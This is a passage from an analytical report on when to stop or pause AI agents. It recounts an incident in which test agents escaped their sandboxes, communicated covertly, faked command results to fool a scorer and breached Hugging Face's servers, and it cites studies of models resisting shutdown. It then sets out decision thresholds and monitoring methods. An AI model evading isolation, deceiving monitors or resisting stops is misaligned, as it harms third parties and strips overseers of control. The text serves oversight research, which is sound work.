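Milder corrections can have side effects too. When Chen and colleagues added an instruction to avoid legally or ethically questionable acts to 400 of their scenarios, harmful behaviour by GPT-4.1 fell from 20 to 17 per cent. The instruction prevented harm in about 8 per cent of scenarios, but harm appeared in another 5 per cent that had been harmless before. The researchers attribute the new cases to the instruction. Some could be due to chance, since a model can respond differently to the same scenario each time. Repeating the test without the instruction would have shown how many.

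### When a reaction is a cost of stopping

An agent can react to a stop only between learning of it and losing the ability to act. If the employee revokes the database password without warning, the agent has no chance to change the billing files in response, unless it has another way in. The 97 per cent rate would not apply here, because Schlatter and colleagues put the shutdown mechanism where the models could reach it.

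An agent can get around a stop if any route to the harm remains open. A second password in a forgotten file would let it back into the database, and a connection to another agent might too. Perez describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI test agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, which suggests it is unsafe to assume that all the routes are known.

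The agent's reaction matters more in a controlled stop, because the overseer needs it to cooperate a little longer, for example to finish the record it is moving. The overseer can limit the risk by also cutting off the agent's access. Suppose the employee asks the agent to finish its current record and stop, then revokes the password ten seconds later whatever the agent does. At forty files a minute, an agent that ignores the request will change about seven more files. If it ignores 4 per cent of requests, asking first leads to an average of less than a third of an extra file being changed, and even at Qwen's worst rate of 47.5 per cent the average is only about three. That risk is probably worth taking to avoid losing a customer's record. It would not be if the agent were sending large payments, or if it could use the ten seconds to copy the password somewhere else.

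Cutting the agent's access from outside does not prevent the slower reactions, which come from later training. A developer can still teach the next model to avoid interruptions by training on the interrupted run, or teach the agent to leave things out of its account by penalising what it reports. Both effects depend on what people do with the record afterwards, so the employee does not need to weigh them while the billing files are changing.

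## What waiting can cost

In June 2026, staff at OpenAI found that AI agents in a hacking test were misusing one of the company's servers, and they let the test continue. Two weeks later, agents in a new round of the same test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before the breach, but it stopped them only once and restarted the tests two days later.

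Three accounts appeared on 26 August. A technical report by OpenAI covers the whole incident, including the company's response, and a shorter company post summarises it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did and why. Two staff from METR, which assesses AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research wrote it after six days at OpenAI. Their review did not cover the company's response, and nearly all the agent records they read date from 7 July or later. We therefore rely almost entirely on OpenAI's account of what responders knew and decided in May and June.

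### The chances to stop before the breach

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access, and OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. But they could all fetch software from one internal package server, and they found ways to leave messages for one another and reach the internet through it.

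The first chance to stop came in late May, during training runs for unreleased models. A team inside OpenAI saw an agent using this improvised message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access. Pausing a training run while engineers closed the channel would have delayed a research model that no customer depended on. Training continued. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) dates the start of training for a new, "highly persistent" model to 11 June, when the message board was still available to it. That model later drove the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found that during one training run that contributed to the model, agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more and more often and were sometimes rewarded for it. Nobody knows how different the model would have been if OpenAI had closed the channel in May,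 but stopping the model in July could not undo what it had learned.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a systematic search for open network ports. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using the server to leave each other messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required.

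OpenAI does not explain this advice, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company's report includes none of its employees' reasoning. One plausible explanation is that agents in a hacking test are bound to set off security alarms, and a team that stopped the test every time would never finish it. But the responders had already investigated the alarm and knew that agents meant to work separately were sharing a channel, which was not normal even for a hacking test.

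Stopping the run on 27 June would have done little harm compared with most stops. The run served no customers and controlled no machinery, and staff could have restarted it later. The main loss would have been computing time, though OpenAI has not published how much. The test results were also less useful than they seemed, because a test can't accurately measure what each agent can do alone when the agents share their discoveries.

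OpenAI's decision on 27 June to wait gave the agents another week on the server. They installed their own programs, ran commands, and shared credentials until their activity overloaded the server, which failed late on 4 July. The known damage from the decision had so far been confined to OpenAI.

The failure led to the only stop OpenAI made before the breach. On 5 July responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken over the server. They took it offline, preserved its contents and revoked the agents' credentials, and OpenAI paused a number of evaluations. The stop caused little extra disruption, since the server had already failed. A rebuilt server was running less than six hours after responders opened a security incident.

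The rebuild also erased the message board, though only as a side effect. The leaders handling the incident did not know the board existed or why it mattered, even though one team had seen it in May and responders had identified it in June. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue. Consistent with that view, in early July it repaired the server but changed nothing about the agents that had broken into it.

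On 7 July OpenAI approved a restart. Keeping the tests paused would have delayed measurements of its models by more days. Researchers launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. The first agents in METR's records started at about 21:00 UTC. Around three hours later, agents had reached the internet again, and by the afternoon of 8 July they had a new way to exchange messages.

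### From the new channel to the breach

For the next three days, nobody at OpenAI knew there was a decision to make. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. Three hours after the first message on what became the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Stopping these agents at any time before 11 July would have been the most direct way to prevent the breach, because they carried it out, and OpenAI would still only have had to repeat the test.

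The breach began early on 11 July, when an agent obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server. About eleven and a half hours later, agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. Less than 13 hours after that, they had gone from controlling one process to holding administrator powers across several groups of machines. They eventually ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack.

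In the database example, the agent changes billing files at a steady rate of forty a minute, so the employee can estimate the harm of another five minutes from the last five. The damage to Hugging Face did not build up steadily. On 10 July, an overseer who judged the agents by the harm they had done since the restart would have expected another day of waiting to do little harm.

Around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators. METR does not know why, but suspects that an outside process killed them. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. The accidental stop probably contributed to this, though the attack was also producing little that the agents wanted. The agents still running copied source code on 13 July, the day Hugging Face locked them out.

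Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff then rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. Much of the harm from waiting fell on Hugging Face, which had no say in whether OpenAI stopped its tests. OpenAI would have borne the losses from stopping them. An overseer that counts only its own losses will tend to wait too long in such cases.

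### The hours after the last alert

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were attacking the company's own research network. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stop them, though not immediately.

| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
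|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual use of credentials |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to the monitoring tool |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine outside their own isolated environment |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the ExploitGym runs |

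More than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first stop. OpenAI does not say when its responders knew enough to act, so some of the delay may have been unavoidable. But investigating while the system keeps running is a form of waiting, even if nobody decided to wait, and here it allowed most of the harm listed in the table.

By 20 July OpenAI had blocked all new ExploitGym runs. That day its staff found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two after the attack, which helped OpenAI recognise its own agents as the attackers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, dates this recognition to a week after the breach.

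OpenAI eventually made a far larger stop than the one its staff had rejected in June. It shut down the whole family of research models and paused some training of the models it planned to release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. That pause was partly due to the abilities of its next model, Astra, and not only to the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also reports that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company.

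### Whether a stop on 27 June would have prevented the breach

A stop on 27 June would probably not have prevented the breach if OpenAI had followed it with the kind of restart it carried out from 5 to 7 July. The July attack did not depend on the June run. Its agents started on 7 July or later, on a rebuilt server, with a new message board and a different security flaw. After an earlier stop and restart, the same events might have happened eight days sooner, with Hugging Face breached around 3 July.

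The best argument that an earlier stop would have helped is that the responders on 27 June had identified the message board, which the leaders on 5 July didn't know about. Investigators who started with the board would have had to explain why supposedly isolated agents were cooperating, and they might have reached the team that had seen the same thing in May. If OpenAI had refused to restart until it could explain the cooperation, it might have run its reasoning monitors on the next round of tests or found other ways to keep the agents apart. This is plausible, but it assumes that people would have used the pause well, and they did not in July.

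The July pause is also only weak evidence that stopping doesn't work. It lasted about two days, which staff spent repairing a server. The agents it halted did no further damage during that time. OpenAI's mistake was to decide, without understanding what had gone wrong, that it was safe to start again.

OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on how much blame the early decisions deserve. In the technical report, OpenAI writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the shorter account published the same day, it changes "could" to "should". "Should" seems right for 27 June. The responders could not have known that a breach would follow, but they had found unexplained behaviour by capable agents in a test that was easy to interrupt. An unnecessary stop would have done little harm, so even a fairly small chance of serious harm would have justified one.

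### Waiting with and without understanding

The 27 June decision barely counts as waiting, because OpenAI does not describe watching the agents more closely afterwards. Its next recorded response came eight days later, after the agents had overloaded the server. In effect, the delay risked whatever harm the agents could do in eight days.

The usual reasons for letting a fleeing driver go are that the driver will probably slow down and that police can make the arrest later. Neither applied here. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to escape from OpenAI, so holding back gave them no reason to behave better. The longer they worked, the more likely they were to find the message board. An overseer would normally know its own agents, but OpenAI failed to recognise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face supplied the evidence.

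Better monitoring could have changed this. OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, leaving ample time to stop the runs. The agents were often frank in their reasoning. One noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" before continuing, and a remark like that is much harder to mistake for ordinary test activity than a port sweep.

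This estimate warrants caution for two reasons. First, OpenAI knew about this incident when it improved the monitors used in its investigation, and a monitor adjusted to recognise past behaviour will perform better on that behaviour than on something new. Second, an alert helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June someone received an alert, investigated it correctly and let the run continue. OpenAI has since told responders to pause an activity if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes.

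Monitoring can also get worse while an overseer waits. METR found faked command results in about 7 per cent of the agent records it examined. All the examples it noticed were small tests of a technique that agents were developing to deceive the automated scorer, not people, but a record that misleads a scorer can also mislead an overseer. There was far too much material for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse the records. It could not rule out that the model had misrepresented some of them.

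*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another case, which OpenAI handled differently. The company had released a model built for long tasks to a limited group of its own staff. When the model began to fail in ways that earlier tests had not caught, OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design new tests, and built a monitoring system that reviews the model's work as it proceeds. This is the company's own account, and the misbehaviour was less serious than the break-in at Hugging Face. Still, it shows that the pause was useful because people learned something from it before they let the model continue.

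An overseer who wants to wait needs to understand what the agent is doing and check often enough to act before its next serious step. On 11 July, agents ran their first command on Hugging Face's servers about eleven and a half hours after the first disclosure of its data. An overseer who checked every hour and could recognise what they saw would have had eleven chances to intervene in that time, while one who checked once a day might have had none.

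### How often nobody stops an AI system

The OpenAI case attracted two long investigations because of its seriousness, so it can't show how often people fail to stop AI systems. To look for a wider pattern, Perez analysed 1,213 of about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of these (80 per cent), including 340 where a stop was available.

Two language models from different laboratories coded the incidents independently, following a protocol Perez had written beforehand. Fixing the protocol in advance made it harder to adjust the definitions to suit the results, and using two models gave some protection against the quirks of one. But the models' agreement was limited, so the count of 340 is best treated as a rough estimate. Deciding whether someone could have stopped a system means imagining what might have happened, often from a brief report that does not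 say who had the power to intervene.

Two coders who each answered "yes" at random in 35 per cent of cases, about the share that 340 represents, would still agree almost 55 per cent of the time. Even perfect agreement would not prove the answers correct, since both models could make the same mistake when a report left out a fact.

Perez also found that where a stop was possible but absent, physical harms and harms from AI agents mostly lacked a technical means of stopping the system. For informational, economic and societal harms, the legal or institutional authority to stop it was mostly missing. A better stop button for an agent will not help if the only person who notices the harm has no authority to use it.

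Sometimes people have both the means and the authority to stop a machine and still don't. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026 and got caught in the steps, his shirt tightening around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, though any of them could have. He died ten days later. In that case it is easy to say that someone should have stopped the escalator sooner.

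It is much harder to say so for the 972 AI incidents as a group. Some harms are complete before anyone can react. If a system publishes a false accusation and people read it at once, stopping the system might prevent the next accusation but not that one. In other cases a stop might have done more harm than the incident, for example by cutting off thousands of people to prevent a minor error. "No stop" describes what people did, and whether they should have acted differently depends on what the stop would have damaged.

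The collection also contains only incidents in which harm occurred. If staff notice an agent behaving oddly, decide to watch it and nothing goes wrong, they may have no incident to report. As with police pursuits, researchers would also need records of cases in which someone chose to wait and no harm followed. OpenAI's decision of 27 June would have looked like one of those cases for the first few days.

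## Calculating whether to stop now or wait

When an alarm goes off, an overseer can't know whether waiting will turn out to be harmless, but can estimate which choice does less harm on average. Suppose the choice is between stopping the agent now and letting it run while someone checks the alarm, then stopping it only if the misbehaviour is real. The estimate depends on five quantities:

- **t** is the time the check takes.
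- **p** is the probability that the alarm is real.
- **S** is the cost of a stop, such as half-finished work and customers cut off.
- **H** is the harm the agent does during t if the alarm is real.
- **D** is the extra harm of stopping now instead of after the check, again if the alarm is real. The stop might provoke a harmful reaction, or erase evidence that someone could have copied in the meantime.

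Assume for now that the check is always right and costs nothing, and that confirmed misbehaviour is always bad enough to justify a stop. The costs are then:

| | Alarm is real | Alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Stop now | S + D | S |
| Check first | H + S | 0 |

On average, stopping now costs S + pD and checking first costs p(H + S). Stopping now is therefore cheaper when

S + pD < pH + pS

which rearranges to

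(1 − p)S < p(H − D).

The left side is the average cost of a needless stop, and the right side is the average harm that a prompt stop prevents. If H is greater than D, dividing both sides gives the rule: stop now when

p/(1 − p) > S/(H − D).

The left side is now the odds that the alarm is real. For example, a probability of 20 per cent is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. As a probability, the threshold is S/(S + H − D). If H is no greater than D, a prompt stop prevents no harm on balance, and the overseer should check first.

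If the alarm is real, the overseer pays S whether they stop the agent now or after the check. An expensive stop is therefore a reason to check first only because the alarm might be false. The invented figures below show how much the threshold can vary for an agent that costs $20,000 to stop.

| Harm during the check (H) | Extra harm of stopping now (D) | Stop now if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $0 | 80% |
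| $50,000 | $0 | 29% |
| $50,000 | $30,000 | 50% |
| $500,000 | $0 | 3.8% |

In the third row, if the alarm is real, stopping promptly prevents $50,000 of harm but causes $30,000, a net gain of $20,000. Stopping for a false alarm costs the same amount, so stopping promptly is justified only if the alarm is at least 50% likely to be real.

Medicine has an older version of this rule. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's model, in which a doctor treats a patient once the probability of disease passes the point where treating and not treating are equally good. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat suspected malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

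A high p alone does not justify stopping, because it may be too late for a stop to prevent much. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed simulated household tasks to the same point, then compared letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, and quitting. When a monitor gave the agent a failure score above 0.7, handing over was best in 46 per cent of cases and quitting in 48 per cent, and the score could not be used to tell the two groups apart. Similarly, if an agent has already emailed the whole customer list to a stranger, an immediate stop may achieve little even if the overseer is certain of the misbehaviour.

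### How likely the alarm is to be real

People tend to overestimate p when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1 run in 1,000, and its monitor catches 90 per cent of the bad runs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the good ones. In 100,000 runs:

- 100 runs are bad, and the monitor flags 90 of them.
- 99,900 runs are good, and the monitor flags 999 of them.

Only about 8 per cent of the alarms (90 of 1,089) are real. That is high enough to justify stopping the agent at once if it could do $500,000 of damage during the check, but not in the other three rows of the table. If D is zero, stopping immediately on this alarm is worthwhile only if H is above about $222,000.

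A monitor that caught every bad run would raise p only from 8 to 9 per cent, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 47 per cent. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as monitors, reports the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately, and an overseer needs both. A single accuracy figure is nearly useless here, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9 per cent of the time.

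Some companies' monitors raise far fewer alarms than this. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real run triggered the highest level. The false-alarm rate for moderate alerts was therefore at most about 1 in 10,000. But if only 1 run in 100,000 involved real misbehaviour, about 8 per cent of the alarms from a monitor with that rate would again be real. Nobody knows what OpenAI's monitor missed, so we can't tell from its alert count how common misbehaviour was.

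Experiments support the basic calculation. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested a monitor that gave failing runs a higher risk score than successful ones about 94 per cent of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or sent the agent a warning. On one set of questions, intervening cut one model's success rate from 64 to 38 per cent, because it caused many runs to fail that would otherwise have succeeded.

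They calculated that if such an intervention rescues a fraction r of failing runs and derails a fraction d of successful ones, it raises the success rate only when the share of runs that fail exceeds d/(r + d). This has the same form as the stopping rule, with d in place of S and r in place of H − D. In a 50-task pilot on simulated household tasks, r was about 12 per cent and d about 56 per cent, giving a threshold of 82 per cent. The agent failed 89 per cent of the time, so intervention would be expected to help slightly. In the full test of 202 tasks, warnings raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points.

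The rule can also be used to calculate how low the false alarm rate must be for stopping on every alarm to be worthwhile. With H at $50,000 and D at zero, stopping on every alarm from the example monitor would beat checking first only if the monitor wrongly flagged fewer than about 1 good run in 440. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) derived a similar limit for simulated robot arms, where stopping meant resetting the robot and starting again. Even with a detector that spotted every failure immediately, never intervening was the better policy if more than 2.0 to 3.3 per cent of successful runs were interrupted. For a real monitor that watched for lack of progress, the limit was about 1 per cent on one set of tasks, but the monitor interrupted 7 per cent. The limit was lower partly because the monitor's alarms for failing runs came late, on average at step 133 of 220,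 when there was little time left to save. In these simulations a failure only wasted time, so the limits would be higher for an agent that could do serious damage.

### The value of keeping options open

Checking first is valuable because the overseer can still stop the agent afterwards. Economists call this option value, meaning the extra value of being able to change a choice once more information arrives. At p = 8 per cent and H = $50,000, stopping now costs $20,000, while checking first costs an average of about $5,800. On average, checking saves about $18,300 by avoiding needless stops and adds about $4,100 in harm, so being able to decide later is worth roughly $14,200.

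Option value can also be a reason to stop the agent. If the agent deletes the only copy of a file, nobody can restore it. A pause can preserve both options if the agent does no harm while suspended and can resume where it left off. Pausing is better than checking while the agent runs if the pause costs less than p × H, the average harm it prevents. The table compares the average costs at p = 8 per cent, with D at zero and an invented cost of $1,000 for the pause.

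| Harm during the check (H) | Stop now | Check while it runs | Pause, then check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $20,000 | $2,100 | $2,700 |
| $50,000 | $20,000 | $5,800 | $2,700 |
| $500,000 | $20,000 | $43,000 | $2,700 |

The pause is nearly the best choice in the first row and clearly the best in the other two. Its cost is the same in each row because H no longer matters once the agent stops acting. These figures assume the pause is reversible. If pausing broke a connection that took staff a day to restore, much of S would have to be added to the cost of the pause.

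A milder response also made false alarms less harmful in the robot simulations. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used the same alarms to start a short recovery manoeuvre instead of a full reset, the extra harm from intervening fell to between a third and a thirteenth of what it had been. On the main tasks, the recovery manoeuvre was still not clearly better than leaving the robot alone.

### When the check can be wrong

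A real check can miss misbehaviour. Suppose it misses a fraction m of real cases, and each missed case goes on to do harm L before someone deals with it. Misses add m(L − S) to the average harm per real case, because each one causes L but avoids the harm S of a stop after the check. Adding this to H gives the new threshold.

With H at $50,000, D at zero and L at an invented $1 million, the threshold falls from 29 to 12 per cent if the check misses 1 real case in 10. The overseer should still check first if an alarm has an 8 per cent chance of being real. If the check misses 1 in 5, the threshold falls to 7.5 per cent, and the overseer should respond to the same alarm by stopping the system at once.

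A check can also wrongly confirm a false alarm. The overseer then stops the system needlessly anyway, so checking first has less benefit. If the check wrongly confirmed half of all false alarms, the overseer would have to halve S in the rule, because checking would avoid only half of the needless stops.

Checks also take staff time, so some alarms aren't worth checking. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how an imperfect test splits the doctor's single treatment threshold into two. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, tests between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one. An overseer can use the same two thresholds to decide whether to ignore an alarm, check it, or stop the agent.

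Repeating a check helps less than it seems to if the same mistake can recur. *Many Steps into One* (2026) cites research showing that language models' errors are correlated. If one model mistakes a harmless database command for an attack, a similar model may make the same mistake. A person who looks up whether the job required the command provides more independent evidence.

### Harm that grows or cannot be undone

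An overseer can also use the rule to work out the longest check to allow. In the database example, suppose each wrongly changed billing file costs $50 to repair, so forty files a minute cause $2,000 of harm a minute. With S at $20,000, D at zero and p at 8 per cent, checking is the better choice if it ends before the harm reaches $222,000, which takes 111 minutes. If the harm instead started at $2,000 and doubled every five minutes, it would pass $222,000 after 34 minutes, and it would quadruple if the check overran by ten minutes.

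*When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) proves a general version of this for an ideal decision-maker. Making delay more harmful can only widen the range of situations in which raising the alarm immediately is best. In practice, it is hard to know how fast harm will grow, as it was before the Hugging Face breach.

If harm can't be reversed, H has to include the value of what is lost, since there is no repair bill. An average can also be misleading if one loss would be ruinous. A company might survive a hundred needless stops at $20,000 each but not one loss of $50 million, so it should stop the system at a lower probability of harm than the rule gives. If people could die, the overseer may prefer setting a maximum acceptable chance of death to arguing over the price of a life.

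If H is large enough, the rule implies that the agent shouldn't run at all. The example monitor misses 10 bad runs in every 100,000 runs, so about 1 in 9,900 unflagged runs is bad. If H were above roughly $200 million, stopping even the unflagged runs would cost less on average than letting them continue. An agent that could do that much harm before someone finished checking a run needs tighter limits on what it can do before it is started.

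### Many agents with the same fault

When a thousand copies of an agent share one fault, the harm during a check (H) may be a thousand times larger. If the harm from stopping them all (S) is also a thousand times larger, the threshold for stopping does not change. Usually, H and S grow at different rates. Revoking one shared password may stop every copy with little harm, which lowers the threshold. If the staff who repair half-finished work can handle only a few cases at once, S grows faster than the number of agents, which raises the threshold. H can also grow faster than the number of agents, as it did when OpenAI's agents shared discoveries and helped one another.

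Alarms on several agents can be much stronger evidence of a fault than an alarm on one. Suppose a fault affects either both of two agents or neither, and the monitor flags both. If the monitor's errors are independent, the second alarm raises the probability that the fault is real from 8 to 89 per cent. But if both agents are doing the same unusual but permitted job, and the monitor wrongly flags that job, the second alarm adds almost no evidence. An overseer should check whether one harmless cause could explain fifty alarms before treating them as fifty pieces of evidence.

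A shared fault makes checking easier, because the overseer can pause and inspect one copy, and what they learn will probably apply to the rest. The other 999 keep running in the meantime, so H must include whatever they might do.

### Raising the alarm soon enough

The calculation starts when the alarm goes off, but an agent may already have been misbehaving for some time. Statisticians study this delay in a field called quickest change detection. A stream of measurements changes pattern at an unknown moment, and the aim is to detect the change as soon as possible without too many false alarms.

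The standard method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), keeps a running score. Each measurement raises the score if it fits the new pattern better than the old one, and lowers it otherwise. The score never falls below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't hide a later change. An alarm goes off when the score reaches a chosen threshold.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the average of noisy measurements rises from 0 to 0.1 at measurement 500. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the change is invisible to the eye. The CUSUM method, with a threshold of 2, detected it after 60 more measurements. Lowering the threshold to 1 would have made detection faster but caused a false alarm at measurement 112.

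The 60-measurement delay in that single run was lucky. Under a standard approximation, a threshold of 2 gives an average delay of about 250 measurements and a false alarm about every 1,000. A threshold of 1 gives an average delay of about 90 and a false alarm about every 190. Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 cuts the delay by almost two-thirds but makes false alarms more than five times as frequent. For a given false-alarm rate, doubling the size of the shift cuts the delay by roughly three-quarters.

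Researchers have begun to use these methods on AI systems. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) defines the change as the point where a language model starts inventing facts. In the cases its detector caught, it took 11 to 13 tokens (short pieces of text) to detect the change, compared with 31 for a simpler method at the same false-alarm rate. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses CUSUM to monitor whole agents and learns only from healthy runs, which is useful because most companies have few recorded examples of serious misbehaviour. But a detector has to look for roughly the right kind of change. *Many Steps into One* shows that if the detector's score still falls on average after the real change, the delay can become extremely long.

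The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on how common failure is. In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that adds up evidence step by step and stops a coding agent once the total reaches a set level. It wrongly stopped 13.6 per cent of the runs that needed no intervention, a rate far too high for catching misbehaviour that occurs in 1 run in 1,000. But this agent, which used a small model, produced correct outputs only about 18 per cent of the time, so most of the runs the monitor might stop were failing anyway. The monitor cut the text the model processed by 34 per cent and raised the share of correct outputs to 21.6 per cent.

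### How much warning SafetyDrift gives

If a monitor can predict misbehaviour, the overseer may have time to finish a check before any harm occurs. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) measures how much warning is possible when a sequence of steps seems harmless one at a time but adds up to a violation, as when an agent reads a confidential file, summarises it and emails the summary outside the company.

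Researchers recorded 357 runs of agents in a simulated workplace, covering 40 tasks. At each step, they noted the most sensitive data the agent had seen, the most powerful tool it had used and whether its actions were reversible. They then used fixed rules to assign the step one of five risk levels, from safe to violated. From 285 of the runs, they estimated how often agents moved from one level to another, and used this to calculate the chance of a violation within the next few steps. Their monitor raised an alarm when that chance passed a threshold.

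In the other 72 runs, the monitor caught 94.7 per cent of the violations and wrongly flagged 11.8 per cent of the clean runs. The alarm came an average of 3.7 steps before the violation, and usually between 2 and 7. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6 per cent of the violations and wrongly flagged 38.2 per cent of the clean runs.

If an agent takes ten seconds per step, 3.7 steps take 37 seconds. An automatic pause could easily happen in that time, but a person would struggle to open the log and understand it. A ten-minute check would finish long after the violation, so H would include all of the resulting harm.

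The chance of a violation depended heavily on the type of task. In research and communication tasks, an agent at the second-lowest risk level had an 85 per cent chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance stayed below 5 per cent at every risk level. If the violation were a leak that cost $100,000, the expected loss from allowing five more steps would be $85,000 in the first case and less than $5,000 in the second, so stopping the agent at a cost of $20,000 would be worthwhile only in the first.

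Task type may explain most of the monitor's success. Violations occurred in every communication run and 80 per cent of data-handling runs, but in only 6 of the 157 technical runs. Across all 357 runs, flagging every communication and data-handling task at the outset would have caught 97 per cent of the violations and wrongly flagged 12 per cent of the clean runs. The monitor's main advantage over that crude rule is that it lets an agent work until the risk rises.

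The violation rates are probably too high as well. The classifier could detect that an agent had sent email after reading sensitive data, but not whether the agent had removed the sensitive parts first. More than half of the test runs ended in a violation, so 9 in 10 alarms were correct. If agents misbehaved in only 1 run in 1,000, fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be correct at the same error rates.

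### Deciding with poor estimates

S is usually the easiest quantity in the rule to estimate, because it depends on systems the overseer can inspect. The frequency of rare misbehaviour is much harder to estimate. A 50-task pilot worked for Vasudev and colleagues because their agent failed most of the time, but if an agent misbehaves in 1 run in 1,000, there is a 95 per cent chance that 50 runs will contain no misbehaviour. Even 3,000 clean runs show only that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. Estimates can also become outdated. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that when a system's behaviour changes, earlier guarantees about a monitor's accuracy may no longer hold.

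The effect of a stop is also uncertain. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, calculated that restarting an agent on the advice of a monitor with 90 per cent accuracy could lower the success rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 35, depending only on how well the new attempt would do. They then used 130 recorded runs on programming tasks to compare restarting with continuing. None of their 103 comparisons had enough data to show which was better by their strict standard, and one apparent gain came from a single failed run. D is probably even harder to estimate, because that requires knowing how the same incident would have gone if the overseer had stopped the agent a few minutes later. A calculation with a badly wrong input can also produce a convincing figure, as the valuation of Roanoke's police chases did.

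Rough estimates are often enough, because the overseer needs to know only whether p is above or below the threshold. Suppose p could be anywhere from 1 to 20 per cent, S is $20,000 and D is zero. The threshold is 80 per cent if H is $5,000 and 29 per cent if H is $50,000. In both cases checking first is better for every p in the range, so the overseer doesn't need a more precise estimate of p. The same reasoning works for a cheap stop, such as the one that OpenAI's staff decided against on 27 June. If S is small enough, even the lowest plausible p is above the threshold, so stopping now is better.

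If H is $500,000, the threshold of 3.8 per cent falls inside the range for p, so the overseer can't tell whether stopping or checking first is better. A reversible pause, or a quicker check that reduces H, may avoid the problem. If neither is possible, the overseer can compare the cost of each mistake. Checking first would cost an average of $5,200 if p were 1 per cent and $104,000 if it were 20 per cent, while stopping would cost $20,000 either way. Stopping could therefore cost about $15,000 more than checking first, but checking first could cost $84,000 more than stopping, so an overseer who can't narrow the range should stop.

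## Choosing how to stop

An overseer who acts on an alarm can usually restrict the agent without shutting it down. The employee watching the billing files could limit the agent to four changes a minute instead of forty, or block every change to a billing file while letting it keep moving customer records. Either step would prevent most of the harm and let much of the work continue.

The table lists six steps, from mildest to most drastic. The times are rough and assume the company set up the controls beforehand.

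| Step | When it takes effect | What carries on | What it can damage | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the agent | At its next action | The same activity at a lower rate | Deadlines | Each action does little harm and someone can reverse it |
| Require approval for each action | At its next action | Reading, planning and approved actions | Staff time | Serious actions are few enough for a person to read each one |
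| Remove write access or one credential | Within seconds, if services check permissions every time | Everything that does not need that access | A change under way, and other work that shares the credential | The harm runs through one known route |
| Pause | At the end of the current action | Commands already sent, and any helper agents | Connections that time out | Nobody knows yet whether the alarm is real |
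| Controlled stop | In seconds to minutes | The agent, until it reaches a safe state | Whatever the agent harms in the meantime | Half-finished work would be costly and the harm is slow |
| Abrupt stop | Immediately, at the place where the overseer makes it | Work that other systems have already accepted | The unfinished step, and records held only in memory | Serious harm could come before a milder step works |

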